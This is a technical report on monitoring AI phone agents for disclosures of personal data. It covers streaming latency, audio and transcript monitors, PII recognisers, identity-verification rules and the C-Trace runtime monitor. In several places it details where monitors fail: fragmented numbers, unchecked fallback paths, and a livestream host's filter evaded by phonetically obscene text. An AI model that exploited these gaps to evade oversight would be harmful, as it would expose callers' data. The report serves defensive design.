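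If GPT-Live generates speech in real time, this delays the sentence about Corbett Street by at least 3 seconds, with 2.7 spent generating it and 0.3 checking it. That delay for one short sentence is at the top of Uniphore's estimate for buffering a whole reply in a cascade. If the check blocks the address, the discarded speech also stays in the model's context, so the agent may continue as though the caller had heard it.

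Holding every reply until it has been checked would make a bank's agent tiresome to talk to, but the address would get through if no replies were held. The bank can avoid this choice for the most obvious disclosures by keeping the address out of the model's context until the caller passes verification, which doesn't depend on how fast the transcript arrives.

### Monitoring the audio itself

A monitor can also work from the outgoing audio, which lets it detect words the transcript omits or gets wrong, and recordings that did not come from the model. But it has to wait for the audio, and often has to run speech recognition on words the system already had as text.

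*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a monitor with two parts that can run in parallel. One classifies the waveform to detect sounds such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or a gunshot. The other transcribes speech and passes the text to a small fine-tuned language model, which checks it for harmful content. The researchers compared this monitor with general audio models prompted to act as judges, using complete clips from seven test sets. For clips with speech, a monitor had to classify both the sound and the words correctly.

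| Monitor | Average accuracy | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 0.871 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.740 | 3.25 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.672 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.575 | 1.83 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.524 | 0.82 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.499 | 1.04 |

The accuracy gap is less relevant to phone agents than it looks. On the researchers' own speech clips, AudioGuard scored 0.832 and Gemini 3 scored 0.357. When Kang and colleagues scored only the judgement of the words, AudioGuard's transcript classifier got 0.936 and Gemini 3, which had the audio, got 0.934. Almost all of the difference on these clips therefore came from recognising who was speaking, which an operator hardly needs for its own agent because it chose the agent's voice. This suggests that a monitor loses little by judging a disclosure from a transcript, as long as the transcript is accurate.

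Transcript accuracy matters. Training the classifier on text that had been converted to speech and transcribed back raised its accuracy from 0.917 to 0.948, averaged over two test sets. A monitor that reads the agent's own text avoids transcription errors.

The speed comparison is also uneven, because Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on a local graphics processor, while the times for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio include network delay. Even so, 1.4 seconds is a long time for a live check. If 1.4 seconds replaced the 0.3 seconds in the short-reply example, and the audio arrived as quickly as the fast transcript, the verdict would come only 0.2 seconds before the address. If the audio arrived at the speed of speech, the verdict would be more than two seconds late.

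The accuracy figures also warrant caution. On one test set, AudioGuard scored 0.890 for getting both parts right but 0.790 for the sound alone. These scores cannot both be correct if they cover the same clips and use the same settings. The clips also cover general harms such as fraud and sexual content. Privacy is one of the classifier's categories, but the tests do not assess whether a particular caller was entitled to hear an address.

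Audio has a clearer advantage when the monitor needs to know who or what is on the line. An agent calling about a debt might reach a shared answering machine, and if it leaves the details, anyone in the household can hear them. The transcript of a recorded greeting may look like a person talking, and it may not include the beep. OpenAI's migration guide suggests sending a copy of the incoming audio to a separate detector that can revise its answer as the call continues, because a short "hello" can turn out to be the start of a voicemail greeting. The application can hold the agent's audio until the detector has enough evidence, which adds a pause at the start of the call.

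OpenAI tells developers to use the audio itself when they need to check the exact wording of a required disclosure, such as a warning that the call may be recorded.

### Every path to the caller

A monitor that reads only the language model's replies can miss speech from other parts of the software. Chen's sales host, for example, could also speak prepared lines when the model was busy or unavailable, and it read out viewers' chat messages and names.

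On the first night, several viewers exploited the speech synthesiser by typing strings that meant nothing in writing but sounded obscene when read aloud. Chen ran three of these messages through Twitch's moderation filter at its strictest setting in every category. The filter stopped none of them because it classifies messages by their written meaning.

Chen then added two checks, one on messages before they reach the model and another on everything the host is about to say, including replies, fallback lines, chat messages and names. The output check works on text. It removes spaces and punctuation before looking for long forbidden terms, so it can catch some terms that are written differently but sound the same when spoken. It matches short terms only as whole words, because an earlier version that matched parts of words also removed ordinary messages containing "join". Chen does not report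 how many violations the check caught or missed, so the case supports checking every path but does not show how well the check works.

Phone agents have similar paths. The software may play a fixed greeting, a line to fill the silence during a lookup, or a prepared apology when the model times out. These lines are harmless while they are generic, but a developer might insert details from the customer's record, as in "Sorry, Ms Marsh, I'm still checking your Corbett Street address." If the application sends this straight to the synthesiser, a monitor attached to the language model will never receive it. In a cascade, the simplest remedy is to put the check directly before synthesis, after all the sources of text have been combined. With a speech-to-speech model, the equivalent place is the application's audio player, and the check needs the text of any recording as well as the model's transcript.

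A monitor that reads only the model's transcript can also raise false alarms. For a notice that needs exact wording, OpenAI suggests that the application play a verified recording instead of asking GPT-Live to say it. The recording isn't in the model's transcript, so the monitor would flag the notice as missing on every call, even when the caller heard it. To avoid this, the application has to send the monitor a record of which recording it played and whether it played to the end.

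## Recognising personal data in speech

Wherever a monitor reads the call, it has to find personal data before it can judge whether the agent may disclose it to the caller. A data recogniser does only the first step, marking the parts of the text or audio that contain personal data such as names, addresses and card numbers.

Developers can build a data recogniser in five main ways. Each misses different cases, so most monitors will need to combine at least two.

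| Method | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with or without a checksum | Card numbers, phone numbers and email addresses in their usual written form | Names, most addresses, and numbers spelled out as words |
| Named-entity models | Names, companies and addresses, using the surrounding words | Misrecognised names, and kinds of data absent from the training examples |
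| Small general classifiers | Kinds of data that the developer describes in a few words | Addresses in pieces; some versions don't locate the data at all |
| Language models | Data whose meaning depends on context, such as whether "76" is an age or a dose | Scattered items in long texts, and they take longer |
| Exact matching against the record | The values the agent has just retrieved | Hints, rounded figures, and data from anywhere else |

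### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the shape of a piece of data, such as four groups of four digits with optional spaces or hyphens between them. Checking text against a pattern takes almost no time. Microsoft's Presidio, a toolkit for finding and removing personal data, is a common way to run such patterns. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes Presidio as highly precise on emails, phone numbers and identifiers but weaker on names and free-form addresses.

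Many long numbers, such as order references and parcel numbers, look like card numbers. Software can remove most of these false alarms with the Luhn checksum, which payment cards use. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. About nine in ten random numbers fail this test, and so does any real card number with a single wrong digit. American social security numbers have no checksum, so software cannot distinguish them from other nine-digit numbers by pattern alone.

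LiveKit's *Redacting PII from agent logs and transcripts* includes a short example that applies four patterns (card, social security number, phone and email) to the agent's reply before synthesis. The example has no checksum. Its phone pattern accepts hyphens and dots between the groups but not spaces, so it would miss "555 010 4477". A 15-digit American Express number would also get through, because the card pattern matches only 16-digit numbers.

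A more serious problem is that the code checks each piece of text separately as the language model produces it, usually a few characters at a time. A card number arrives in several pieces, none with all 16 digits, so the pattern will rarely match even when the agent writes the number correctly. The code needs to hold back the end of the text while it could still be part of a number, which delays those words slightly. LiveKit warns that patterns can miss edge cases and suggests a dedicated detection service for production, but such a service would miss the same number if it received the same fragments.

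### One card number, spoken aloud

Suppose an agent reads out 4012 8888 8888 1881, a card number that payment companies publish for testing. The language model may write it in digits, but developers sometimes tell the model to write numbers as words so that the synthesiser pronounces them properly. The monitor then receives words and needs a normalisation step to convert them to digits.

| Step | Result |
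|---|---|
| The agent's text | "four oh one two, double eight double eight, eight eight eight eight, eighteen eighty-one" |
| Digit-only pattern | No match, because the text has no digits |
| Convert each number word | 4 0 1 2, 88 88, 8 8 8 8, 18 81 |
| Join the groups | 4012888888881881 |
| Check length and checksum | 16 digits, total 90, so it is a valid card number |

The joining step also matters for written digits. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, includes a rule that ignores spaces between groups of digits, so a number still matches when someone has split it up with spaces.

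Conversion is less certain than it looks in the table. "Eighty-one" could mean 81, or 80 followed by 1. The second reading gives 17 digits and a Luhn total of 86, so the length and the checksum both rule it out here. A good normaliser can therefore produce every plausible reading and keep any that passes both checks. This does not help with a three-digit security code or the last four digits of a card, which have no checksum and look like any other short number. In the Helen Marsh call, the bank uses "4417" to help identify her, but no pattern can distinguish it from a time or a price.

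Speakers also break numbers up. The agent may read eight digits, wait for the caller to say "uh-huh", and then read the rest. A monitor that checks each reply separately will miss the full number, so it needs to keep a running string of digits for each speaker and ignore short acknowledgements. Corrections can add extra digits. "Four oh one three, sorry, one two" adds two, so a 16-digit number appears to have 18. The software can handle this case by rechecking the string without the digits just before "sorry", but people correct themselves in many other ways.

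Joining numbers too readily creates false alarms. "Oh, one more thing" contains a 0 and a 1 if the software converts every possible number word, and a price followed by an order number can form one long string. The checksum removes most of these false alarms. But requiring a valid checksum is only safe when the transcript is accurate, because one misrecognised digit makes a real card number fail. This matters little for the text a cascade sends to its synthesiser, but it is a major concern for the caller's speech, where misheard details are common.

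### Names and addresses

Names and addresses have no fixed format. "Marsh" can be a surname or a wetland, and "48 Corbett Street", "number forty-eight, Corbett" and "the Corbett Street flat" can all mean the same place. A named-entity model learns to recognise them from examples in which people have marked names, places and other such items. It uses the surrounding words to label each word, so it is more likely to label a word as a name when it follows "my name is".

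Kaplan (2020), in *May I Ask Who's Calling?*, trained entity recognition models on transcripts from a debt-collection call centre. The transcripts were all in lower case, with no digits or punctuation, so they lacked most of the clues these models normally use. Speech recognition had also garbled many of the names. "Annie Oakley" could come out as "I need oak leaves", while "when did you want to process the refund" became "wendy jeff to process the refund", which appears to contain a full name. The annotators had no audio and sometimes could not tell whether a phrase was really a name.

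Kaplan reported F1 scores, which are high only when both recall (the share of the personal data that the recogniser finds) and precision (the share of its findings that are personal data) are high. One of the better models scored 88 out of 100 on numbers such as phone numbers and customer IDs, 94 on addresses and 50 on emails. Emails were hard partly because callers spell them out ("c as in cat, a, t, at gmail dot com"), so they overlap with names and spellings.

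The address score is less reliable than it looks. It ranged from 62 to 94 across four versions of nearly the same model, and the test set had only 534 speaker turns, so it probably contained few addresses. The call centre's software had removed card numbers, birth dates and social security numbers before Kaplan received the transcripts, so the scores don't measure how well the models recognise those.

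An entity model can learn to handle some recognition errors. Kaplan's models learned word meanings from the client's transcripts, where "choir" often appeared in place of "why you're", so they treated the two as similar. This works for errors that recur, such as a garbled version of the company's name. It probably helps much less with customers' names, because most are rare in the training data.

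Personal data is difficult to recognise in conversation even when the transcript is correct. Cohn, Laish and colleagues (2019) tested several entity-recognition models on hand-made transcripts of American telephone conversations in *Audio De-identification*. A model trained on written medical notes got an F1 of 0.41, while the best one trained on telephone conversations got 0.90. An off-the-shelf model's score on documents is therefore a poor guide to its performance on calls.

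### Small classifiers and language models

The classic entity model can find only the types of entity it was trained on. GLiNER, a newer family of small models, takes the types as input. The developer writes labels such as "person's name" or "home address", and the model scores each stretch of text against them. This suits a monitor because a clinic and a bank need to detect different data.

GLiNER Guard, Minko and colleagues' model, finds personal data and screens for unsafe content in one pass. Its compact version has about 150 million parameters and takes around 20 milliseconds per request on a data-centre graphics processor. Under a load of 193 requests a second, 99 per cent of requests finished within a second, so a busy server could still be too slow for some replies. In practice, Minko and colleagues use the model only for names and addresses, and use rules for phone, card and tax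 numbers.

On their benchmark of 1,810 synthetic Russian texts, the best F1 scores for this combination were 75.7 on names and 68.7 on addresses. The scoring required the exact start and end of each item. Before post-processing, every model they tested scored close to zero on addresses, because it marked the city, street and flat number separately while the benchmark treated them as one item. Exact boundaries matter for software that removes personal data, since leaving "48" in the transcript is a failure. A monitor only needs to detect the disclosure, which it does even if it flags "Corbett Street" and misses the "48", so these scores probably understate how useful the model would be for monitoring.

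*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of 300 million parameters that labels a whole text as safe or unsafe and assigns it to categories of harm, but does not mark where in the text the problem is. This is a different model from that of Minko and colleagues, who also shorten their model's name to GLiGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues' model performed nearly as well as models more than twenty times its size on nine benchmarks of harmful content, but those benchmarks do not measure how well it finds personal data.

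WebRTC.ventures, a development company, added GLiGuard, a 300-million-parameter classifier, to a demonstration voice agent built on LiveKit. When the caller finishes a turn, the software sends the transcript to GLiGuard, which returns one category and a score. The software then either passes the original words to the language model or withholds them. The published code protects the caller's data from the language model but does not check what the agent says. The same check would be of limited use on the agent's replies, because a label such as "contains personal data" does not identify which data, so the monitor would have to treat a verified customer's address and a stranger's address alike.

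Large language models can use more context than any of these. *RedactOR* (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Oracle for medical records. It asks a language model to return each item of personal data together with a few neighbouring words. In "the patient is 76 years old and takes 76 mg of aspirin", the model should return "76 years old" and leave the dose alone. The system then hides the items already found and asks again, so that the model concentrates on what it missed.

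With GPT-4o on 100 written clinical notes, RedactOR had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.98. A short, simple prompt to the same model had a recall of only 0.66 and a precision of 0.56, so most of the performance came from the way the system used the model. Even with a recall of 0.95, RedactOR found every item of personal data in only 79 per cent of the notes, because each note contains many items that could be missed. The same problem would arise in a call where the agent says many pieces of personal data. The test used written notes rather than speech, though, and repeated passes by a large model are hard to complete in time for a live reply.

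Speech can also contain personal data that no list of types covers. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that language models can infer who someone is from the context that remains after software removes names and numbers. An agent that mentions "the account for the bakery opposite the station" has identified a customer, but a recogniser is unlikely to mark any of those words.

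### Matching against the customer's record

A monitor that reads tool results has an advantage over general recognisers because it can search the agent's words for the specific values in the customer's record.

This also helps with spoken forms, because it is easier to list the ways to say a known value than to work out what an unknown string of number words means. For "48 Corbett Street", the software can generate "forty-eight Corbett Street", "four eight Corbett Street" and the version without "Street". It can do the same for a date of birth or an email address. Searching for a few dozen short strings takes negligible time.

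In the Helen Marsh call, exact matching correctly flags "48 Corbett Street", which came from the record, and ignores "12 Alder Road", which came only from the caller. A named-entity model would mark both. Matching also shows whose data it is, whereas an entity model can find a name but not determine whether it belongs to the customer, the caller or a colleague of the agent.

But the method still misses hints, such as when the agent says that the name matches but the address does not. It also needs a rule for approximate amounts, so that it recognises a balance of £1,204.50 when the agent says "about twelve hundred pounds". Short and common values can cause false matches. If the card's status is "active", for example, the software could flag a mention of the bank's "active fraud team". A sensible design would match distinctive values such as street names directly, and require supporting words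 around the rest (for example, "your card is" before "active").

The monitor can match only values it has received, so it will miss data that reached the agent from an earlier call or through its instructions. A general recogniser can help catch this data. If it finds a full address in the agent's speech that appears neither in the record nor in the caller's words, the agent may have drawn on another customer's data or made the address up. Published tests concentrate on general recognisers, so little is known about how well exact matching works on real calls.

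### Trustera, an early live system

Most research on personal data in calls tries to remove the data a caller gave from a transcript or recording, rather than monitor an AI agent. In the survey by Deußer and colleagues, nearly all the speech work processes transcripts or recordings, and the one system described as working on live conversations hides the caller's data from a human agent.

Results from software that removes personal data from recordings apply only partly to monitoring a live voice agent. That software can remove every card number it finds, and removing too much does little harm. A voice agent routinely says names and addresses to verified customers, so most of the personal data a recogniser finds in its speech will be legitimate. Software working on a recording can also use the rest of the call to interpret an unclear word, but it has to work from audio, while a monitor on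 a cascade has the agent's exact text. Recall figures from this research are therefore useful mainly for judging how well a monitor detects personal data in the caller's speech, or in the agent's speech when only the audio is available.

The live system is Trustera, which the company Interactions built for call centres staffed by people. Gouvêa, Dadgar and colleagues (2023), in *Trustera*, describe an early laboratory version. Its purpose was to let a customer read out a card number without the human agent hearing it. It worked as follows:

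1. Two speech-recognition processes transcribed the caller and the agent separately, passing on provisional words as soon as they had them.
2. When a digit appeared in the provisional transcript, a simple classifier predicted what kind of number was coming. It used the digit, the previous 20 words from both speakers, and facts such as which numbers the caller had already given.
3. If the number was sensitive, the software played a beep over the caller's audio to the agent.
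4. The beep ended after more than two words that were not digits, or more than three seconds of silence.
5. The software converted the words to digits and sent them to the payment system.

The classifier could identify a card number from its first digit because the agent had usually just asked for it. This let the beep start early, but not before the first digit. Leaving one digit audible matters little in a sixteen-digit card number, but more in a security code of three or four digits. Gouvêa and colleagues give this as a reason for avoiding larger speech models, which need more of the audio after a word to identify it.

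Trustera's developers trained its classifier on 11,000 real calls and tested it on 359. The accuracy figures are all relative to another model that had the full transcript of each finished call. Trustera's recall on card numbers was 11.6 per cent lower than that model's, and its precision was 24.3 per cent lower. If the other model had found 90 per cent of card numbers, Trustera would have found about 80 per cent, but that model's actual recall is unpublished. On security codes, Trustera's recall was 3.7 per cent higher. A number counted as found only if the software got its beginning, end and type right, so a beep that stopped one digit early would count as a miss.

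The paper gives no delay in milliseconds, but at the product's launch, Smart Customer Service's *Interactions Launches Trustera Redaction Solution* reported that Trustera recognised sensitive data within 200 milliseconds of someone saying it. Interactions' brochure *Protect Your Contact Center* (2022) claims a success rate above 95 per cent on payment-card data but doesn't define success. Neither figure is a test result that anyone outside the company could check.

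Gouvêa and colleagues describe several ways Trustera could leak personal data. If speech recognition mistook the first digit for another word, the beep did not sound. Hesitations and interruptions by the agent also caused leaks, as did ambiguous numbers such as "one hundred twenty", which can mean 120 or 100 followed by 20.

### A streaming system from October 2026

In *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization*, Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak (2026) describe a system designed to hide both a speaker's identity and the personal data they reveal. It transcribes the person's speech, detects personal data in the text and speaks the result in a synthetic voice. They suggest using it for support hotlines and remote therapy.

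Audio enters speech recognition in blocks of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 seconds. On 100 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the median delay between the original speech and the synthetic speech was 711 milliseconds, of which recognition took 669. One of the models that detect personal data adds only 6 milliseconds, which gives the published estimate of 717. That estimate leaves out the lag that builds up because the synthetic speech lasted about a third longer than the original. At that rate, if someone talks for ten seconds, the synthetic speech would end about four seconds after they finish.

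The researchers used two other datasets for detection. SLURP contains recordings of short spoken requests to a home assistant. DialogPII contains synthetic dialogue transcripts without audio, so they imitated streaming by feeding in a few words at a time. The scores below are exact-match F1 scores.

| Detection model | SLURP, correct transcript | SLURP, recognised speech | DialogPII, text | Time per check |
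|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy (entity model) | 87.2 | 54.8 | 53.3 | 4 ms |
| GLiNER Small | 82.6 | 50.6 | 61.2 | 6 ms |
| NVIDIA GLiNER PII | 86.9 | 53.7 | 60.4 | 17 ms |
| Qwen 0.5B (language model) | 83.9 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 39 ms |
| Qwen 1.5B (language model) | 87.5 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 46 ms |

The drop between the first two columns is the clearest measure of how much worse a monitor performs when it must rely on speech recognition instead of the original text. Every model lost more than 30 points when it worked from recognised speech, in which about a quarter of the words were wrong. Part of this loss comes from strict scoring, which counts a misspelled surname as an error even if the system would have removed it. On a looser score that gives credit for near misses, spaCy still fell from 89 to 69.

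Kacprzak and colleagues trained the models on SLURP, which probably explains why they also scored low on DialogPII, even though its text had no recognition errors. GLiNER Small, the best model on DialogPII, missed about four items in ten. The small language models were slower and no more accurate than the specialised ones, although the researchers caution that they did not choose the training settings systematically or intend a careful ranking. The tests covered names, emails, dates, times, places and family relationships, but not card or account numbers.

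### Measuring protection in the audio

Finding a name in a transcript does not guarantee that software will silence the right piece of sound. Cohn and colleagues therefore proposed measures that work on the audio itself. Each word occupies an interval of time, and the word counts as covered if the software silences at least a fraction ρ of that interval. Then:

Recall(ρ) = covered words that are personal data / all words that are personal data

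Precision(ρ) = covered words that are personal data / all covered words

Suppose "Corbett" lasts half a second and the software silences the last 0.3 seconds. That is 60 per cent of the word, so the word counts as protected if ρ is 0.5 and as exposed if ρ is 0.8. If ρ is 1, the word counts as protected only when the software silences all of it.

A low ρ can make a system seem to protect personal data better than it does. Cohn and colleagues' best model had an F1 of 0.90 on correct transcripts but only 0.51 on audio with ρ set at 0.4. At that setting, a word can count as protected even when a listener hears more than half of it, which may be enough to guess a surname. On a live call, it also matters which part of the word the caller hears, because the beginning of a name usually reveals more than the end.

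Speech recognition got about 42 per cent of the personal words wrong, compared with 38 per cent of other words. In a sample of 336 misses, recognition errors caused 45 per cent, the entity model half, and timing errors 4 per cent. Silencing a little extra sound around each word did not improve the best score. These figures are from 2019, and speech recognition has improved since, but the recent SLURP results suggest that recognition errors are still a major cause of misses.

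RedactOR has a second step for recordings that handles speech missing from the transcript. It finds gaps where a detector picks up a human voice but speech recognition produced no words. It then gives a language model the text on either side and mutes the gap if the model classifies it as probably containing personal data. For example, a gap just after "the patient saw Doctor" would probably be muted.

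Singh and colleagues report that this step raised recall by "approximately 10%" on Oracle's internal clinical recordings. They do not say whether this is relative or in percentage points, and they give no starting figure. If recall started at 50 per cent, a relative gain would bring it to 55 per cent and a gain in points to 60 per cent. They also report a gain of about 12 per cent in how often the system caught every direct identifier, with the same ambiguity. Most of the extra muted sound was background noise or idle speech, and they judged that over 84 per cent of the extra sound could be removed without making the record less clinically useful.

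A live monitor can look for the same kind of gap in the agent's speech without relying on a language model's guess, because the application tracks when it plays the agent's audio and which words it has text for. If the agent speaks for two seconds and no transcript or recorded prompt accounts for them, the monitor should log those two seconds as unchecked. Otherwise, an empty transcript would look the same as one containing no personal data.

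## Deciding whether a disclosure was allowed

After a monitor finds "48 Corbett Street" in the agent's reply, it still has to decide whether this caller may hear it. That decision can't depend on the words alone, because the agent may give Helen Marsh her own address after she passes verification but may not give it to a stranger.

Privacy researchers call this idea contextual integrity. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies it to document search, describes a flow of information by five parameters: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the condition for passing it on. On a call the sender is always the agent, so a monitor can leave that one out. It helps to split the condition into the purpose of the disclosure and what has happened so far in the call. The decision is then a function:

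allowed(*d*, *s*, *l*, *p*, *q*) = yes or no

where:

- *d* is the type of data
- *s* is the person it concerns
- *l* is the listener
- *p* is the purpose of saying it
- *q* is the session state

The table keeps the data and the person fixed (Helen Marsh's address) and changes the other inputs. The last two rows depend on rules that Riley's bank does not have, though many operators would want them.

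| Listener | Purpose | Session state | May the agent say the address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh | Confirm where the new card will go | Verified | Yes |
| Someone who says she is Helen Marsh | Confirm where the new card will go | Verification failed | No |
| Her husband, also a customer | Confirm where her new card will go | Verified as himself | Only if the record gives him authority |
| Helen Marsh | Answer a question about opening hours | Verified | No, because the answer does not need it |

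*NeuroFilter* (2026) uses a simpler function with only two inputs, the attribute and the listener's role, such as doctor or insurance agent. That works when the software knows the role from the start. On a phone call, the agent doesn't know at first who is on the line and can judge the caller's role only from what she has established so far, so the session state is hard to do without. Whether a disclosure is allowed also depends on its purpose. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which deals with agents that pass data to outside tools, gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request.

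### What the law requires before the agent speaks

Before disclosing health data, American health providers and insurers must verify the identity of the person asking and that person's authority to have the data. They can skip either check if they already know the answer. The requirement comes from paragraph (h) of eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, part of the privacy rules under the health-insurance law HIPAA. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces the wording, which exempts disclosures under section 164.510. These include disclosures to relatives involved in a patient's care.

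*Verifying the Identity and Authority of a Person* (Moore, 2013) treats identity and authority as separate steps, and a monitor should too. A daughter who calls a clinic about her mother's test results may prove who she is and still have no right to hear them. The session state therefore needs to record both who the caller is and whose data she may hear, which a single "verified" flag can't do.

Telephone companies have a stricter rule for some data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguards on the disclosure of customer proprietary network information* (2014) requires a carrier to authenticate a customer who calls in before it discloses account data, and to get a password before it discloses call details. The details that Riley's bank asks for (card digits, a name, and an address or phone number) would not be enough for call details. The FCC, the American telecommunications regulator,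 strengthened these rules in response to "pretexting", in which someone poses as a customer to get that customer's records.

Neither rule covers Helen Marsh's bank, but both require one event to come before another, which is the form a monitor needs. European law adds a different kind of condition. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring a lawful basis whenever an agent repeats a stored address. Consent is only one such basis. In their example of a shop, marketing requires consent, but ordinary customer support counts as a legitimate interest and does not.

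### Turning a written policy into rules

Laws and company policies are written in prose, so someone has to translate them into conditions that software can check. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that automates part of this work. The tool monitors a personal assistant and checks whether it handles the user's data as the provider promises in its privacy policy.

AudAgent has four language models separately list the kinds of data the policy mentions, with the conditions for collecting, using, sharing and keeping them. The tool keeps an item if at least three models found it. Single models overlook things; Gemini, for example, missed three kinds of data in Anthropic's policy that the other three models found. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, an item that three of four support is correct with a probability of 1/(1 + (0.2/0.8)²),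 or about 94 per cent. Zheng and colleagues accept that independence is an idealisation. An ambiguous sentence could easily mislead all four models in the same way.

For each kind of data, the tool then builds a small state machine that moves from "collected" to "used" to "shared" only while the policy's conditions hold. It also stores a hierarchy of terms, so a rule about "contact information" applies when the agent handles an email address. In blocking mode, AudAgent stops an action that breaks the policy. On three assistants, it added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds to tasks that otherwise took two to four seconds. It was weakest at recognising personal data. Using Presidio, it found 75 per cent of it in one set of 100 texts and 52 per cent in another.

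The hierarchy of terms is probably the most useful part of AudAgent for a phone agent. The compiled policy is less useful, because AudAgent checks what an assistant sends to outside tools, and a public privacy policy seldom specifies when an agent may read an address to a caller. The operator's call procedure is a better source of rules, though a person should check the ones the models extract from it. AudAgent also has a built-in ban on collecting or disclosing American social security numbers, regardless of the provider's policy. A bank could use a similar rule for card security codes, which would need no session state because the agent should never say the code to anyone.

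### Rules about earlier events

Most rules on a call need the session state. Kahani and colleagues' monitor, C-Trace, records each conversation as a sequence of typed events: user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. It labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains and, where it can, the event's purpose, then checks four rules.

| Rule | Condition | How a phone agent could break it |
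|---|---|---|
| Consent | Consent for a purpose must come before any use of data for it, unless the purpose is exempt | Sending a marketing email to a patient who agreed only to reminders |
| Purpose limitation | The operator must have declared every purpose in advance | Exporting a caller's details to an analytics service that nobody declared |
| Data minimisation | A tool call may carry only the data that its purposes need | Adding a date of birth to a refund request |
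| Erasure | After a person asks for deletion, no later event may disclose that person's identifier | Reading back the email address that the caller has just asked the company to delete |

If an event breaks no rule, C-Trace forwards it. If an event breaks a rule but a rewrite can fix it, such as removing the date of birth from the refund request, C-Trace redacts the event and checks it again. Otherwise it blocks the event. A later event cannot undo a violation, so an agent that reads out an address and then verifies the caller has still broken the rule.

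The consent rule, for example, requires every event *i* that uses personal data for a non-exempt purpose π to follow an earlier event *j* in which the person consented to π. Only the application's consent mechanism can create event *j*, so if a user says "I already consented yesterday", C-Trace treats the sentence as ordinary text.

None of the four rules checks who is listening, because C-Trace assumes the user is the person the data is about. But the consent rule is easy to adapt for Riley's bank. For every event *i* in which the agent says data from person *s*'s record, there must be an earlier event *j* in which the caller passed verification for *s*. The next table applies this rule to the lost-card call, assuming the bank's software checks the caller's details and reports the result.

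| Event | What happens | What the monitor records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The caller gives 4417, Helen Marsh and 12 Alder Road | Details the caller supplied |
| 2 | The agent looks up the card | A tool call |
| 3 | The lookup returns Helen Marsh, 48 Corbett Street, active | Protected data about Helen Marsh |
| 4 | The software compares the details | Verification failed |
| 5 | The agent says the name matches but the address does not | No address or other value from the record that the labeller recognises, so the monitor forwards it |
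| 6 | The caller asks which address the bank has | A question |
| 7 | The agent's next reply contains "48 Corbett Street" | An address from Helen Marsh's record, with no successful verification in events 1 to 6, so the monitor blocks it |

The rule catches the address at event 7 but lets the hint at event 5 through, which needs a different kind of check.

The rule works only if the verification event is recorded accurately. If the monitor inferred verification from the conversation, a confident caller could be treated as verified without passing the checks. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark of simulated calls to an energy company, ordinary tool code blocks access to customer records until the caller passes verification, and the agents tested usually complied with this restriction. A monitor could take its verification event from the same code, which would be safer than inferring it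 from the conversation.

C-Trace removes a blocked event from the history that later checks use, and keeps it only in an audit log. That makes sense in a chat, where nobody saw the blocked message. On a phone call, the verdict may come after the caller has heard the address. If the monitor deleted event 7 from its history, later checks would have no record of who said the address first. A monitor for calls has to keep a blocked reply in the session state and record how much of it the caller heard.

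The four rules also constrain tool calls more tightly than speech. The data minimisation rule applies only to tool calls. The consent and purpose rules depend on purpose labels, which C-Trace takes mainly from the tool the agent uses, so a reply without a label would apparently pass both. An operator who wants to limit what the agent says will also have to assign purposes to its replies.

### Testing C-Trace

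Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four text agents: a shop assistant, an airline agent, a medical-records agent and a bank-onboarding agent. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers set them up to carry out requests without refusing, so the results measure the monitor rather than the agents' caution. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each rule. Half the attacks came from a program that reworded a few basic requests, for example by adding urgency or legal language. The other half opened with a prompt from a published collection of attacks. Each agent also handled 100 clean dialogues, half of which looked suspicious.

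The researchers compared C-Trace with two monitors that assess each event without using earlier events. One, called Regex, blocks every tool call that carries payment data, a date of birth, a government ID or health data. The other uses Presidio to detect sensitive items such as card and passport numbers. The table gives the results for the bank-onboarding agent, averaged over both kinds of attack and both kinds of clean dialogue.

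| Monitor | Consent violations let through | Purpose | Minimisation | Erasure | False alarms, share of clean dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 58% | 42% | 48% | 0% |
| Regex | 100% | 23% | 0% | 48% | 99% |
| Presidio | 100% | 57% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| C-Trace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Regex blocked nearly every honest customer because a bank has to collect dates of birth and identity numbers to open an account. Presidio avoided this problem here, but it could not detect whether the customer had consented to marketing or asked for their data to be deleted. An email address, for example, looks the same before and after a deletion request.

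Both baselines are weak, since a blocklist of four data types is about the simplest monitor possible and neither baseline could apply rules about session history. The comparison is good evidence that a monitor needs the session state, but we learn little from it about how C-Trace would compare with another monitor that has it.

C-Trace let through no violations on any of the four agents, which Kahani and colleagues say follows "by construction". To score an attack, a separate program looked for a violation in the events that C-Trace had allowed. For consent, it checked whether a marketing tool ran without earlier marketing consent, which is almost exactly what the consent rule checks. If the monitor and the scorer use the same correct labels, a working monitor will remove every event that the scorer would count. The absence of violations therefore shows that the code implements the rules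 correctly. Versions of the rules in two other formal languages gave the same verdicts on every test sequence.

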